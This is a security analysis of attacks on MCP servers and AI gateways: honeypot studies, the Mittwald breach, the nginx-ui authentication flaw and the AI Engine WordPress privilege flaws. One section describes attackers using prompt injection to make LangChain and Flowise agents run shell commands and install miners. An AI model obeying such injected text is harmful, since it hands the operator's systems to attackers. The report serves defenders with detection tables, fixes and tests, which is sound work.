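
The most direct evidence about tool calls comes from an open MCP server that researchers ran as a decoy between May and July 2026. This evidence is second-hand. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* reprints a threat-sharing service's summary, which does not name the researchers. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy, 596 used the protocol, and 24 went on to exploit the server. Those 24 ran 628 shell commands, read files 255 times and searched a store of secrets 248 times. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with so few attackers, one or two running scripts could account for much of the rise. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon Web Services account, in two cases to run language models at the owner's expense.

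A university experiment over roughly the same months found much less of this. *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a decoy that imitated 14 AI services, including an MCP server, and answered every request from prepared text without running anything. In eight weeks it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of those addresses sent only one request. It recorded few sustained sessions of tool calls, and nobody used the keys the researchers had planted. The difference may be because InferD's MCP server presented an OAuth login, while the other decoy was open and evidently offered a shell, files and secrets.

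The only serious attack InferD caught targeted its imitation of LiteLLM, a gateway that gives applications one address for many language-model providers and holds the keys to all of them. Three sources sent 601 requests containing a program that would have searched the machine for about 80 kinds of named credential and then tried the cloud provider's secret stores. A second version with extra modules arrived three days after the first, so somebody was still developing it.

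### Wiz's 90 days of honeypots

A larger study by Wiz, *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, also centred on LiteLLM. eSecurity Planet's report on the study, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2 September 2026), describes attacks on "LiteLLM and MCP servers", and Wiz uses similar words. However, the decoys Wiz names are LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB and Ollama, none of which is a stand-alone MCP server. Both attacks that Wiz lists under MCP were on MCP features inside LiteLLM. Wiz gives no totals for attacks or attackers.

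One of the two was a login bypass, CVE-2026-59822. When LiteLLM's MCP gateway failed to validate a caller's token, it created a user record with no restrictions instead of refusing the request, so any token worked. The example that Wiz published is a request for a list of models, not a tool call. Someone guessing weak keys to use a language model for free might send the same request, so it is thin evidence of an attack on MCP.

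The evidence for the other flaw, CVE-2026-42271, is much stronger. LiteLLM lets users test an MCP server's settings before saving them. With stdio, the client starts the server as a child process, so the test ran whatever command the settings contained. Attackers submitted settings for an invented server, with a command that installed a cryptocurrency miner and then returned a valid MCP handshake so that the test appeared to succeed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026. An attacker who combined it with a flaw in Starlette, a Python web framework, needed no login, and Wiz cites outside researchers who link the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using both flaws. The 601 requests in Luxembourg apparently targeted the same test feature.

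The other attacks Wiz saw did not involve MCP. Attackers who had got into LiteLLM read its master key from the running program's memory, because a search of the disk would not have found it. They also used prompt injection (text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions) to make agents on LangChain, Flowise, OpenWebUI and Node-RED run a shell command. The command looked up a domain name the attackers controlled, so they could see that it had worked. Successful sessions ended with a cryptocurrency miner. Wiz saw the resulting processes but not the prompts, so the prompt in its report is a reconstruction.

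GreyNoise argued in 2025 that the risk lay in mistakes in particular programs, not in deliberate targeting of MCP. Its point about mistakes has held up well, as attackers have exploited flaws in LiteLLM and a missing login check in nginx-ui, a web control panel. But some attackers now target MCP deliberately, writing programs that imitate an MCP server's replies.

### Speed, automation and actual breaches

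Decoys can measure how quickly attackers act. InferD received its first probes within hours of going online. In Pillar's data, a group that resold access to language models tested endpoints 2 to 8 hours after public scans had found them. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the first attempts to exploit a different LiteLLM flaw came within days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026, and that only eight IP addresses sent nearly 600 requests over six weeks. Attackers test stolen keys even faster. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026), which covers five days of observation, found that they tested most of the planted AWS keys in less than 90 seconds, which means that software did the testing.

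Attacks on decoys don't show how many real servers were breached, because a decoy accepts attacks that a patched server would refuse, and its owner chooses the bait. The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of attackers, as Zenity's eight addresses show. To estimate breaches from an attack rate, a researcher would also need to know how many exposed servers have the same flaw and how many hold anything worth taking. The published scans don't establish either.

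Reports of real intrusions add a little evidence. In August, Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at organizations' own AI systems, including a LiteLLM gateway. In another case, attackers ran shell commands through Kestra, a workflow automation program, then installed a miner and collected data. However, these targets were gateways and workflow tools, not MCP servers.

A breach disclosed in November began at a public MCP server. Mittwald, a German web host, ran the server so that customers could connect AI assistants to its control panel, mStudio. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives a timeline based on the company's statements. An attacker tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October the attacker registered another account, exploited the flaw five minutes later, and read the session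 tokens of customers who had used the server. A session token proves that someone has already logged in, so each one gave access to mStudio with that customer's rights and without a password. Mittwald noticed the breach on 4 November and counted 56 compromised customer projects. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that a second attack followed in the night before 12 November and that the company shut down mStudio logins again. The published accounts do not establish whether the second attack used anything taken in the first.

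Mittwald's director believes that the attacker used AI, because the logs show only seconds between steps and a person would have taken much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the company offered no other evidence and that conventional scripts are just as fast.

### Why abuse looks normal, and which records would show it

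The attacker at Mittwald went unnoticed for eight days partly because he acted like a customer. On an open MCP server, he would hardly have needed to. If a stranger calls the bookshop's `look_up_order` once for every order number from 1 to 5,000, the database receives 5,000 correct queries from the shop's own account, which is allowed to make them. No query fails, so there is no error to set off an alert. Wiz therefore recommends prevention above all, by requiring a login or giving the backend credentials fewer permissions.

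By default, the web server's log usually records the time, the sender's address, the path and the status code, but not the body of the request. Every call to every tool goes to `/mcp`, so an order lookup and an export of the customer list can leave nearly identical lines. The July 2026 version of MCP also puts the tool's name in the `Mcp-Name` header, which an operator can add to the log with a small settings change. The order number is still in the body, so the MCP server has to record it.

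Stolen data may also leave in ordinary replies. The program that Hammouchi and Lenzini captured would have put the stolen credentials in the description of an invented tool and returned them in its reply to `tools/list`. Wiz saw attackers return command output in the same way. A firewall that checks for new outbound connections would miss this because the data travels back over the connection the attacker opened.

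The records in the table would help. The first row follows advice from Santander Pelaez, the fourth from Wiz, and the fifth from Hammouchi and Lenzini. The third draws on Wiz's earlier study of exposed servers. The other two follow from how MCP servers use backend credentials.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Requests to `/mcp` or `/sse` in the web server's log | Scanning, if the host runs no MCP server |
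| Each tool call, with time, caller, source address, tool name, arguments and size of the reply | A caller who tries every tool or works through every order number |
| Prompts sent to an agent that has a shell | Requests for secrets or for commands |
| Programs started by the server | A shell or a miner where the server should start neither |
| The content of replies to `tools/list` | A tool that the operator never wrote, or a description full of keys |
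| Where backend credentials are used, from the cloud provider's log | The server's key in use on somebody else's machine |

The second row is the most useful for an ordinary tool, but only if the server can tell callers apart. Without a login, the server can identify a caller only by IP address. Giving each call an ID and passing it on to the database also helps an investigator match a suspicious query to the call that caused it. But arguments and prompts often contain customers' personal data, so the log itself becomes worth stealing and needs its own access limits and a deletion date.

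Speed, the clue that Mittwald's director found in the logs, is a poor way to detect attackers on an MCP server, because the legitimate callers there are AI agents, which also take seconds to complete steps that would take a person minutes. Counting the different tools or records each caller uses should distinguish attackers from legitimate agents better, though a customer's agent doing the annual accounts may also be flagged.

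A decoy inside a company causes fewer false alarms than one on a public server, where a customer's language model might call a fake tool because of its description. *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a fake server listed only in the agent configuration on a programmer's machine, where an intruder looking for other systems to attack would find it. Almost nobody else has a reason to contact it, so even a single request deserves attention.

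## nginx-ui: a login check missing from one address

nginx is a web server that often stands in front of other programs. It receives each visitor's request, handles the encryption and passes the request to the program that should answer it. Administrators normally control nginx by editing text files. nginx-ui is an open-source panel that lets them do this from a browser, and its maintainers added MCP support so that an AI assistant could make the changes too. In March 2026 Yotam Perkal, a researcher at Pluto Security, reported that one of the two web addresses behind this feature did not require a login. The flaw became CVE-2026-33032, with a CVSS score of 9.8 out of 10.

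### Two addresses and one handler

nginx-ui used MCP's older two-address transport. A client opened its stream at `/mcp`, received a session ID, and included that ID with every tool call it sent to `/mcp_message`.

In nginx-ui's code, a programmer registers each address separately and lists its middleware, meaning the checks that run before the handler (the function that processes the request). Two of these checks mattered here.

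| Address | Purpose | Checks the IP allowlist | Requires a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/mcp` | Opens the stream and the session | Yes | Yes |
| `/mcp_message` | Receives every tool call | Yes | No |

Both addresses led to the same handler. The missing check is hard to notice in normal use because it produces no error. A legitimate client that logs in at the first address gets correct replies from the second with or without the check.

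Pluto attributes the missing check to developers thinking of the stream as the connection that needs protecting and the message address as just a data pipe. There may also have been a practical reason. nginx-ui's clients put their secret in the `/mcp` address, after a question mark, but the `/mcp_message` address the server sent back contained only the session ID. A client that used that address unchanged would have failed a login check there, so a programmer may have found that the feature worked only without one.

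### An empty list that admitted everyone

The allowlist check did run on `/mcp_message`, but a fresh installation has an empty list, and the code allowed everyone when the list was empty. GCVE's *GHSA-H6C2-X2M2-MWHF* (2026), a database copy of the maintainers' advisory, shows that the default settings limit login attempts but give the allowlist no initial value.

An empty list could mean that nobody may connect, or that the owner has not set a restriction yet. nginx-ui's programmers chose the second meaning, so the check failed open. That is convenient for someone who has just installed the panel on a rented server and wants to connect from home. In their advisory, the maintainers suggest considering the opposite default. A new owner would then have to add an address before using MCP remotely, which seems a small inconvenience given that the feature can rewrite the web server's configuration.

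Filling in the list helps, but the check always admits requests that appear to come from the machine itself. If a proxy on that machine forwards outside traffic and the panel uses the proxy's address instead of the caller's, all of that traffic appears local. Corgea's *github.com/0xJacky/Nginx-UI*, a list of published advisories, includes a later flaw, CVE-2026-107804, in which the panel's bundled proxy could bypass IP allowlists.

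### What the twelve tools could do

Pluto counted seven tools that change the server and five that read from it.

| Tool | Effect |
|---|---|
| `nginx_config_add` | Creates a configuration file and reloads nginx |
| `nginx_config_modify` | Changes an existing configuration file |
| `nginx_config_enable` | Turns a site on or off |
| `nginx_config_rename` | Renames a configuration file |
| `nginx_config_mkdir` | Creates a directory |
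| `reload_nginx` | Makes nginx load its configuration again |
| `restart_nginx` | Restarts nginx |
| `nginx_config_get` | Reads a configuration file |
| `nginx_config_list` | Lists the configuration files |
| `nginx_config_base_path` | Gives the directory where they are |
| `nginx_config_history` | Shows earlier versions |
| `nginx_status` | Reports whether and how nginx is running |

The configuration determines which program receives each request and what visitors see. A new file takes effect only when nginx reloads, and `nginx_config_add` writes the file and reloads nginx in one call. If the bookshop's website ran behind nginx, an attacker could change the configuration so that nginx forwards every customer's request to the attacker's machine, which then passes it on to the shop. nginx decrypts each request before forwarding it, so the attacker could read passwords and session cookies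 while the customer's browser still showed the shop's valid certificate. In Pluto's test, a second machine used `nginx_config_add` to make nginx serve a page the researchers had written.

An attacker could also make nginx log the login tokens of administrators who visit the panel through it. According to Pluto, one such token is enough to read the key nginx-ui uses to sign all its tokens and then forge a login for any user. Deleting the attacker's configuration file would not stop someone who already has the key from forging logins.

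Pluto and the maintainers add that reloading nginx with an invalid configuration would take it offline. That is doubtful, since nginx normally checks a new configuration and keeps the old one if it finds an error. An attacker could still cause an outage by turning the sites off with `nginx_config_enable`.

The five reading tools are less dangerous, but configuration files reveal the addresses of internal servers and sometimes contain credentials. According to *MCP Module* in Nginx UI's current documentation, callers with read-only access can no longer fetch private keys through `nginx_config_get` or `nginx_config_history`.

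### Whether one request was enough

Pluto's summary describes the attack as a single unauthenticated call, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Nginx-ui MCP Flaw Actively Exploited in the Wild* repeats this. The sample request in the maintainers' advisory contains neither a login nor a session ID. But in Pluto's step-by-step account, the attacker first opens a session at `/mcp` using a value called `node_secret`, and only the second request lacks credentials. The recorded demonstration is labeled "Auth sent: NONE", but its requests to `/mcp_message` carry a session ID.

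The mcp-go library, which nginx-ui used for MCP, rejects any message without a known session ID. Each ID is random, too long to guess, and valid only while its stream is open. Both addresses share a handler, but the library handles each request according to its address, so a stranger can't open a session through `/mcp_message` either. A real panel should therefore have answered the advisory's sample request with an error.

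In every affected version, an attacker therefore needed the secret or another valid login to get a session. Nginx UI's *Node* documentation describes the secret as a value that nginx-ui servers use to identify themselves to one another. The secret also opens the panel's ordinary API without a password, so anyone who had it could already manage nginx and gained little from the missing check.

Strangers could get the secret through a companion flaw, CVE-2026-27944. NVD's *CVE-2026-27944 Detail* explains that in versions before 2.3.3, anyone could download a full backup from `/api/backup`, and a header in the same reply contained the keys to decrypt it. The backup contained user credentials, session tokens and the private keys of the sites' certificates. The Hacker News reports that it also contained `node_secret`. A stranger could therefore download the backup, use the secret to open a session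 and call any tool without being given a password.

| nginx-ui version | Backup open to strangers | Login missing from `/mcp_message` | What a stranger needed to call a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.3.3, with MCP | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because the backup supplied the secret |
| 2.3.3 | No | Yes | The secret, another login or a live session ID |
| 2.3.4 and later | No | No | The secret or another login |

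On the oldest versions, the attacker didn't need the MCP flaw, because the stolen secret also gave access to the ordinary interface. On 2.3.3, the missing check mattered mainly if a live session ID leaked. The ID was part of the web address, which servers and proxies often log. Someone who could read such a log during a session could call tools without knowing the secret. The replies would have gone to the legitimate user's stream, but an attacker doesn't need to see the reply to add a configuration file.

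Clients sent the secret in a web address too, so it could leak in the same way. CVE-2026-107807 later covered this problem. An attacker who had taken the secret from an old backup could also keep using it after an upgrade, until the owner changed it.

The score of 9.8 is for an attacker who needs no privileges. If the attacker needs an ordinary account and everything else stays the same, the score drops to 8.8. That is a better score for the missing MCP check alone, while 9.8 is fair for a panel that had both flaws.

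### The fix and a test for anonymous callers

The maintainers fixed the flaw by adding to `/mcp_message` the login check that `/mcp` already had. The change took 27 characters on one line.

They also added a regression test to catch the fault if it returns. The test empties the allowlist, because a filled one might block the request first and hide a missing login check. It then sends a request without credentials to each of the two addresses and requires status 403 from both. The test would have failed on the old code, because mcp-go answers a message without a session ID with status 400.

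The test names its two addresses, so it would not notice a third that somebody added later without a login check. A broader test would ask the web framework for every registered address and require a refusal from all except the deliberately public ones. For the bookshop it might look like this in outline:

```
public = {"/", "/books", "/login"}

for method, address in app.all_routes():
    if address not in public:
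        reply = send(method, address, credentials=None)
        assert reply.status in (401, 403)
```

A programmer who adds an address must then protect it or put it on the public list, where a colleague can question the decision. The same test would have caught nginx-ui's open `/api/backup`. It can't show whether a customer with a valid login can use staff-only tools. Checking that requires a separate test for each kind of user.

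Many frameworks also let programmers attach the login check to a whole group of addresses. A new address in the group then gets the check automatically unless the programmer deliberately removes it.

nginx-ui has since changed its MCP login. Clients now use a single address and send a token in a header, and the server rejects credentials in web addresses. The old pair of addresses still works for older clients, with the same login and the same separate permissions for reading and writing.

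In the release notes for a later version, *github 0xJacky/nginx-ui v2.5.0*, Nginx UI's maintainers warn anyone who ever ran 2.3.6 or earlier that stolen credentials may still work after an upgrade. They tell owners to upgrade, then replace the node secret and the key that signs login tokens, change any other credentials stored in the panel, and review its administrator accounts and access logs. Version 2.5.0 starts replacing the shared secret with a separate key for each controlling server.

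### From report to exploitation

The dates below come from Pluto, Nginx UI's *Releases*, OSV's *CVE-2026-27944* (2026) and Recorded Future's *April 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026). Recorded Future is a company that tracks attackers and runs decoy servers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 February | The maintainers release 2.3.3, which closes the backup flaw |
| 4 March | Perkal reports the missing login check |
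| 5 March | The backup flaw's public record appears |
| 14 March | The maintainers commit the fix for `/mcp_message` |
| 15 March | They release it in version 2.3.4 |
| 28 March | They publish an advisory with a sample request |
| 1 April | Recorded Future's decoys record exploitation |
| 13 April | The security company VulnCheck adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities |

Pluto's article says the release came one day after its report, but its timeline gives eleven days, which is still quick. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, also dates the report to early March, so eleven is almost certainly right. The release notes for 2.3.4 mention only "several security patches" and urge everyone to update, without naming MCP. Owners had thirteen days to install the fix before the sample request appeared in the advisory, and attackers began using the flaw four days after that.

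The public evidence shows that attackers tried the flaw, but it does not identify a real server that they took over with it. Recorded Future's *March 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists the flaw among 31 that attackers exploited in March, while the company's April report dates the exploitation of its decoys to 1 April. Recorded Future does not explain the difference, though the two reports may refer to different observations. The Hacker News found no details about the attacks. A decoy might also accept the advisory's sample request and count it as exploitation, although a real panel should reject the request because it lacks a session ID.

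The number of panels at risk is also uncertain. Pluto searched Shodan for the small icon that nginx-ui shows in a browser tab and found 2,689 reachable panels, most on the default port, 9000. Recorded Future later counted 3,002. The icon doesn't show the version, so both figures include panels that were already safe. Pluto also cites 430,000 downloads of nginx-ui's packaged version, but one owner may download it many times.

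### Disagreement about the affected versions

An owner who looked up the flaw could find at least three answers to whether a panel was safe.

| Source | Versions it lists as affected |
|---|---|
| Pluto and Recorded Future | 2.3.3 and earlier |
| The official CVE record | 2.3.5 and earlier |
| Singapore's cybersecurity agency | All before 2.3.6 |
| GCVE's copy of the advisory, and the Go vulnerability database | Up to 1.99 |

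The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), also states that no patch was available when the record was published on 30 March, but the maintainers had released one two weeks earlier. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026), an alert issued on 17 April, put the upper limit of affected versions at 2.3.6. nginx-ui is written in Go, and the Go vulnerability database gives 1.99.0 as the last affected version.

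Pluto's answer has the best support, because its researchers checked the source code and identified the change that fixed the flaw. In practice, understating the range of vulnerable versions would matter more than overstating it. A scanning program that relied on the official record would tell the owner of a patched 2.3.4 panel to update again, while one that relied on the limit of 1.99 would pass a vulnerable 2.3.3 panel as safe. Rapid7 avoided the dispute by advising everyone to install 2.3.6, which was then the latest version.

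### Powers without the matching checks

Pluto argues from the nginx-ui case that when developers add MCP to an existing application, the new endpoints inherit the application's full powers "but not necessarily its security controls". Later flaws in the panel support this better than the original one does. In April the maintainers restricted the configuration commands that could make nginx run code. Several advisories in Corgea's list then reported that the MCP configuration tools did not enforce this restriction. Another reported that they bypassed the one-time password that nginx-ui requires before sensitive changes. By then the MCP addresses required a login, but the tools behind them still lacked checks that the maintainers had built for the rest of the panel.

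However, developers also forgot checks in parts of nginx-ui unrelated to MCP. Corgea's *Nginx-UI Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Backup Download with Encryption Key Disclosure* classes the flaw in `/api/backup` as missing authentication for a critical function, the same category as the MCP flaw. Strangers could also claim the first administrator account on a newly installed panel. Other sensitive addresses lacked the one-time password check, and the first attempt to add it missed a group of them. Corgea's 82 entries cover 41 distinct flaws, and only five of those mention MCP in their titles, though five may still be a lot for such a small part of the program.

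Pluto says it has seen similar faults in several other MCP servers, including allowlists that admit everyone by default and OAuth scopes that the server advertises but never enforces. It doesn't say how many servers it examined, so the claim is useful as a warning but doesn't show how common the problem is. Its other named example, a pair of flaws in an MCP server for Atlassian's products, fits less well because that server is a separate program that connects to Atlassian's applications, and the flaws were in the server's own code.

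MCP makes a forgotten check more dangerous because all the tools share an address. The omission on `/mcp_message` exposed twelve functions, and it would also have exposed any tool the maintainers added later. Developers can reduce this risk by putting the most important checks inside the functions that do the work. For example, if the function that writes nginx's configuration checks the caller's rights and rejects dangerous commands, those checks apply whether a request comes from the browser, the programming interface or an MCP tool.

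## AI Engine for WordPress: one permission for every tool

nginx-ui's programmers left the login check off one of its two MCP addresses. AI Engine, a plugin for WordPress, had a check on every MCP address, but the check let in the wrong people, and anyone who passed it could use every tool.

AI Engine is a plugin, or add-on, for WordPress, a free program for building and running websites. It adds chatbots and writing aids to a site. Jordy Meow develops the plugin and publishes it under the name Meow Apps. In 2025 he added an MCP server, which lets assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT edit posts, moderate comments and manage accounts. More than 100,000 sites use the plugin, including some that have never turned on the MCP server.

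Three flaws in the way the server admits callers became public in less than a year.

| Flaw | Published | CVSS | Affected versions | Who could use every tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5071 | June 2025 | 8.8 | 2.8.0 to 2.8.3 | Anyone with an account on the site |
| CVE-2025-11749 | November 2025 | 9.8 | 3.1.3 and earlier | Anyone at all, if the owner had turned on "No-Auth URL" |
| CVE-2026-8719 | May 2026 | 8.8 | 3.4.9 | Anyone with an account on the site |

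### WordPress roles and a single yes or no

Every WordPress account has a role. A subscriber can do little more than log in and edit their own profile. A contributor can also write drafts, an author can publish their own posts, and an editor can change everyone's posts and comments. An administrator can do all of this and also manage accounts, settings and plugins. Each role is a set of named permissions called capabilities, such as `edit_posts` and `create_users`.

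Code that does something sensitive should first check that the caller has the matching capability. WordPress leaves most of these checks to the code behind the screen or web address that receives the request. Its internal function for creating an account, for example, does not check the caller's capabilities. Programmers who add a new way to call such functions therefore have to add the checks again.

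AI Engine's MCP server had one permission check, a function called `can_access_mcp`. It ran before each request, and any request that passed could use any tool. NVD's *CVE-2025-5071 Detail*, the US government's record of the June 2025 flaw, lists seven of the tools. The table shows each one with the role that WordPress normally requires for the same work.

| Tools | Effect | Lowest standard role that can do this across the site |
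|---|---|---|
| `wp_update_comment`, `wp_delete_comment` | Edit or delete comments | Editor |
| `wp_update_post`, `wp_delete_post` | Edit or delete posts | Editor |
| `wp_create_user`, `wp_update_user` | Create accounts or change them, including their roles | Administrator |
| `wp_update_option` | Change site settings, such as the role that new accounts receive | Administrator |

WordPress already had the distinctions in the last column. With server-level permission, the MCP server made no use of them.

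### June 2025: any account would do

Wordfence, a company that sells a firewall for WordPress and pays researchers who report flaws, found the first problem itself on 21 May 2025. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) prints the code. In outline, it worked like this:

```
allowed = the caller is logged in to WordPress

if the owner has set a token:
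    if the request carries that token:
        allowed = yes

return allowed
```

Suppose the bookshop's website runs on WordPress and every customer has a subscriber account. A customer logs in and sends a request to the MCP address without a token. Because the customer is logged in, `allowed` is already yes. If the shop's owner has not set a token, the code checks nothing further. If the owner has set one, the code looks for it in the request but leaves `allowed` unchanged when it is missing. Either way, the customer can then call `wp_update_user` and change their own role to administrator.

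The token could only grant access, so setting one let in programs without a WordPress login but did not keep customers out. An owner who set a token would naturally assume that callers now needed it. Wordfence attributes the gap to a missing test for an empty token, but that explanation is a little narrow, because in the printed code a wrong token has the same result as a missing one.

The check blocked visitors without an account, which is why the score was 8.8, but anyone could create an account on a site with open registration.

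A similar mistake in another plugin did far less damage. All in One SEO, which more than three million sites use to manage their search listings, had an address that reported how many AI credits the site had left. According to Search Engine Journal's *All In One SEO WordPress Vulnerability Affects Over 3 Million Sites*, the programmers forgot the capability check there, so any contributor could read the site's AI access token and spend its credits. The address had no other function, so the flaw exposed nothing else. In AI Engine, a faulty access check let a subscriber become an administrator. Administrators can upload plugins, which run as programs on the web server, so the attacker could then install a backdoor.

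Meow released version 2.8.4 on 18 June, four weeks after the report. In that version, `can_access_mcp` required an administrator by default. If the owner had set a token, the server refused any other caller without a valid one.

### October 2025: the token in a public list

Some AI applications let users enter the address of an MCP server but don't let them add a token in a header. AI Engine originally also accepted the token as a parameter at the end of the address. The June repair seems to have disabled this method by accident, because the new code rejected any request without the header before checking the parameter.

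Another setting, "No-Auth URL", also did without the header. Despite its name, it still required the token, but in the URL path, so a client would connect to something like `/mcp/v1/SECRET/sse`. The address was meant to be kept secret, because anyone who knew it could connect.

WordPress, however, publishes an index of its programming interface at `/wp-json/` so that other software can discover what a site offers. Every address a plugin registers appears there unless the programmer opts out. AI Engine's programmers had not opted out, so the index listed the address with the token in it. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in AI Engine* (2025) credits the discovery to Emiliano Versini, who received a bounty of $2,145.

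The plugin treated any request with the token in its header as coming from the site's administrator. Someone with no account on the site could therefore read the token from the index and use it to create an administrator account. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8.

Versini reported the flaw on 4 October. Wordfence confirmed it and told Meow on 14 October, and version 3.1.4 followed on 19 October. Wordfence says the flaw was one day old when Versini reported it. If that is right, sites were exposed for a little over two weeks, and the official range of "all versions up to 3.1.3" includes many releases that did not have the flaw.

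The fix added one setting, `show_in_index => false`, wherever the plugin registered an address containing the token. This removed those addresses from the index but did not invalidate tokens that someone had already copied, so owners also had to replace theirs. The token stayed in the path, which MCP's rules forbid, so it could still leak through logs, as nginx-ui's secret could. According to release notes from Meow Apps (2026), the settings page has displayed an address containing the token since 5 November 2026, for applications that cannot send headers.

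### May 2026: a subscriber with a genuine token

On 12 May 2026, version 3.4.9 added OAuth login to the MCP server. AI Engine's *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a way to connect Claude Desktop and similar programs without a shared token. The user logs in to WordPress and approves the program on a consent page, and the program receives a token tied to that user's account. In principle, this is better than a shared token because the site can identify the user behind each connection, and the owner can revoke one connection without affecting the others.

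In version 3.4.9, any logged-in user could open the consent page, so a subscriber could approve their own program and obtain a valid token for it. When the program used the token, the server correctly authenticated it as the subscriber but then gave it access to every tool. Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) attributes this to a missing check for administrator privileges.

In February, AI Engine had added an access control with three levels (admin, read-write and read-only) that might have limited the damage. The changelog describes it as role-based, but the level applied to the whole server rather than to each caller. *CVE-2026-8719*, an anonymous blog post from May 2026, prints the code and reports that the default level was admin, which made every tool available. Choosing read-only would presumably have kept a subscriber from creating accounts, but the default added no protection.

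The code that let subscribers in was older than version 3.4.9. The June 2025 patch, as Wordfence printed it, already had a branch that granted access to any user with a valid OAuth token without checking the user's role. The 3.4.9 code in the blog post has the same branch, with the same programmers' comments. The change history explains why nobody reported the problem for eleven months.

| Date | Version | OAuth in AI Engine's MCP server |
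|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | 2.8.4 | Present, and the check accepts any valid token |
| By early July 2025 | 2.8.5 | Switched off |
| 12 May 2026 | 3.4.9 | Back with a new login, and the check again accepts any valid token |
| 16 May 2026 | 3.5.0 | Only administrators can approve a program or use a token |

Meow switched OAuth off in 2025 because of a different flaw. During an OAuth login, the site sends the user's browser back to the program with a short-lived code, which the program exchanges for a token. Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.4* (2025) explains that the plugin did not check where it was sending the browser, so an attacker could have the code sent to their own address. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6238* (2025), the record for this flaw, shows that Wordfence reserved the CVE number on 18 June, the day 2.8.4 came out.

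Version 2.8.5 stopped loading the plugin's OAuth code, so the permissive branch had no tokens to accept. The record of CVE-2025-6238 does not mention that the branch also lacked an administrator check. Either the branch stayed in the file unused or a programmer later copied it back, and it took effect again when OAuth returned. ZeroPath's *Brief Summary* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, places the gap in code new in 3.4.9. The consent page was new in that version, but the line that accepted the token dates from 2025.

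It is less certain whether subscribers could have exploited version 2.8.4 in the same way. The printed check would have accepted a subscriber's token, but the published code does not show whether the 2.8.4 login would have issued one. The official record of CVE-2026-8719 lists only version 3.4.9.

Version 3.5.0 checks that the user is an administrator before it shows the consent page, when the user submits the form, and each time a program uses a token. The check at each use matters most after an upgrade, because it disables tokens that subscribers obtained during the four days when 3.4.9 was the newest release. It also blocks tokens that belong to former administrators.

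One automated test could have caught both the June 2025 flaw and the one that followed in May 2026. It would connect as a subscriber through every login method the plugin supports, call `wp_create_user`, and check that the plugin refuses. A test without credentials, like nginx-ui's, would have passed on both faulty versions.

### Why the repairs kept one check

Meow did not explain in the patches why it kept a single permission, but the reason was probably the server's intended user, a site owner who wanted an assistant to do an owner's work. Site owners are already administrators, so restricting the server to administrators fixed the security problem without taking anything away from them.

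Requiring an administrator was also much quicker, since it meant changing only a few lines in one function. To divide the permission, Meow would have had to choose a capability for every tool, including those that companion plugins add, and then check that existing connections still worked. With the flaw published and sites waiting for an update, the small change was the sensible choice. It is less clear why Meow did not divide the permission once the emergency was over. The site-wide levels of February 2026 were at best a partial solution.

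Keeping the single check gave every connection an administrator's powers, however small its task. An assistant meant only to correct spelling could also create accounts. If someone stole its token, or if text on a web page misled the model, the owner could lose the whole site.

The check also became hard to relax. The code in 3.5.0 includes a hook that a later version could use to admit other users, and according to ZeroPath, a comment beside it warns that weakening the check would bring the privilege escalation back. Because one permission covered every tool, an owner who wanted to let an editor use the post tools would have had to give the editor the account tools too.

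Meanwhile, Meow kept adding tools behind the shared check. In January 2026 it added a module that runs SQL queries on the site's database, and in February it added 25 tools for managing an online shop. Tools that install plugins and themes followed in September, tools that change AI Engine's own settings in November, and on 1 December a tool that updates WordPress itself. Some of these tools are only in the paid version. With each addition, a mistake in the check could do more damage, even if the check itself had not changed.

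AI Engine has tools that write plugin and theme files, which are PHP programs that the site runs. The plugin's directory page, Meow's *AI Engine* (2026), assures owners that the MCP tools do not run arbitrary code, but this is hard to accept for a site where the file-writing tools are on. Meow has put unrestricted PHP execution in a separate plugin that switches itself off on live sites.

### Checks inside the tools

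A flaw that came to light in July 2026 showed most clearly what the single check had hidden. WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026) reports that the MCP account tools never verified that the caller could act on the account in question. In WordPress's multisite mode, one installation hosts many sites, each with its own administrators, and a network administrator oversees them all. An administrator of one site could therefore take over any account on the network, including the network administrator's.

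This flaw, CVE-2026-75796, affected versions 2.8.0 to 3.6.0, so it remained after the fixes of June 2025, October 2025 and May 2026, which all concerned who could gain access. Here the caller was an administrator and passed the access check legitimately. Version 3.6.1 fixed it by adding capability checks to the account tools themselves.

Meow has since begun to divide the permission. Version 3.8.0, released in September 2026, lets a site owner give access to editors, who can change only the content they could already edit in WordPress. Version 3.8.3 can also offer tools that other plugins register through WordPress's Abilities interface, and each of these tools keeps its own permission check. In October, Meow added a switch that lets the owner make an individual connection read-only.

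Dividing permissions by tool introduced new mistakes. In October, Meow Apps fixed a flaw that let editors publish types of content they should not have been able to publish. Another flaw let shop managers, a role added by the WooCommerce shop plugin, edit administrator accounts through MCP. These cases are a fair reason not to expect too much from tool-level permissions, since more checks give programmers more chances to make a mistake. The editor flaw affected content but not the site's accounts or settings. The shop manager flaw was as serious as the older ones because any error in a tool that edits accounts may give an attacker control of the site.

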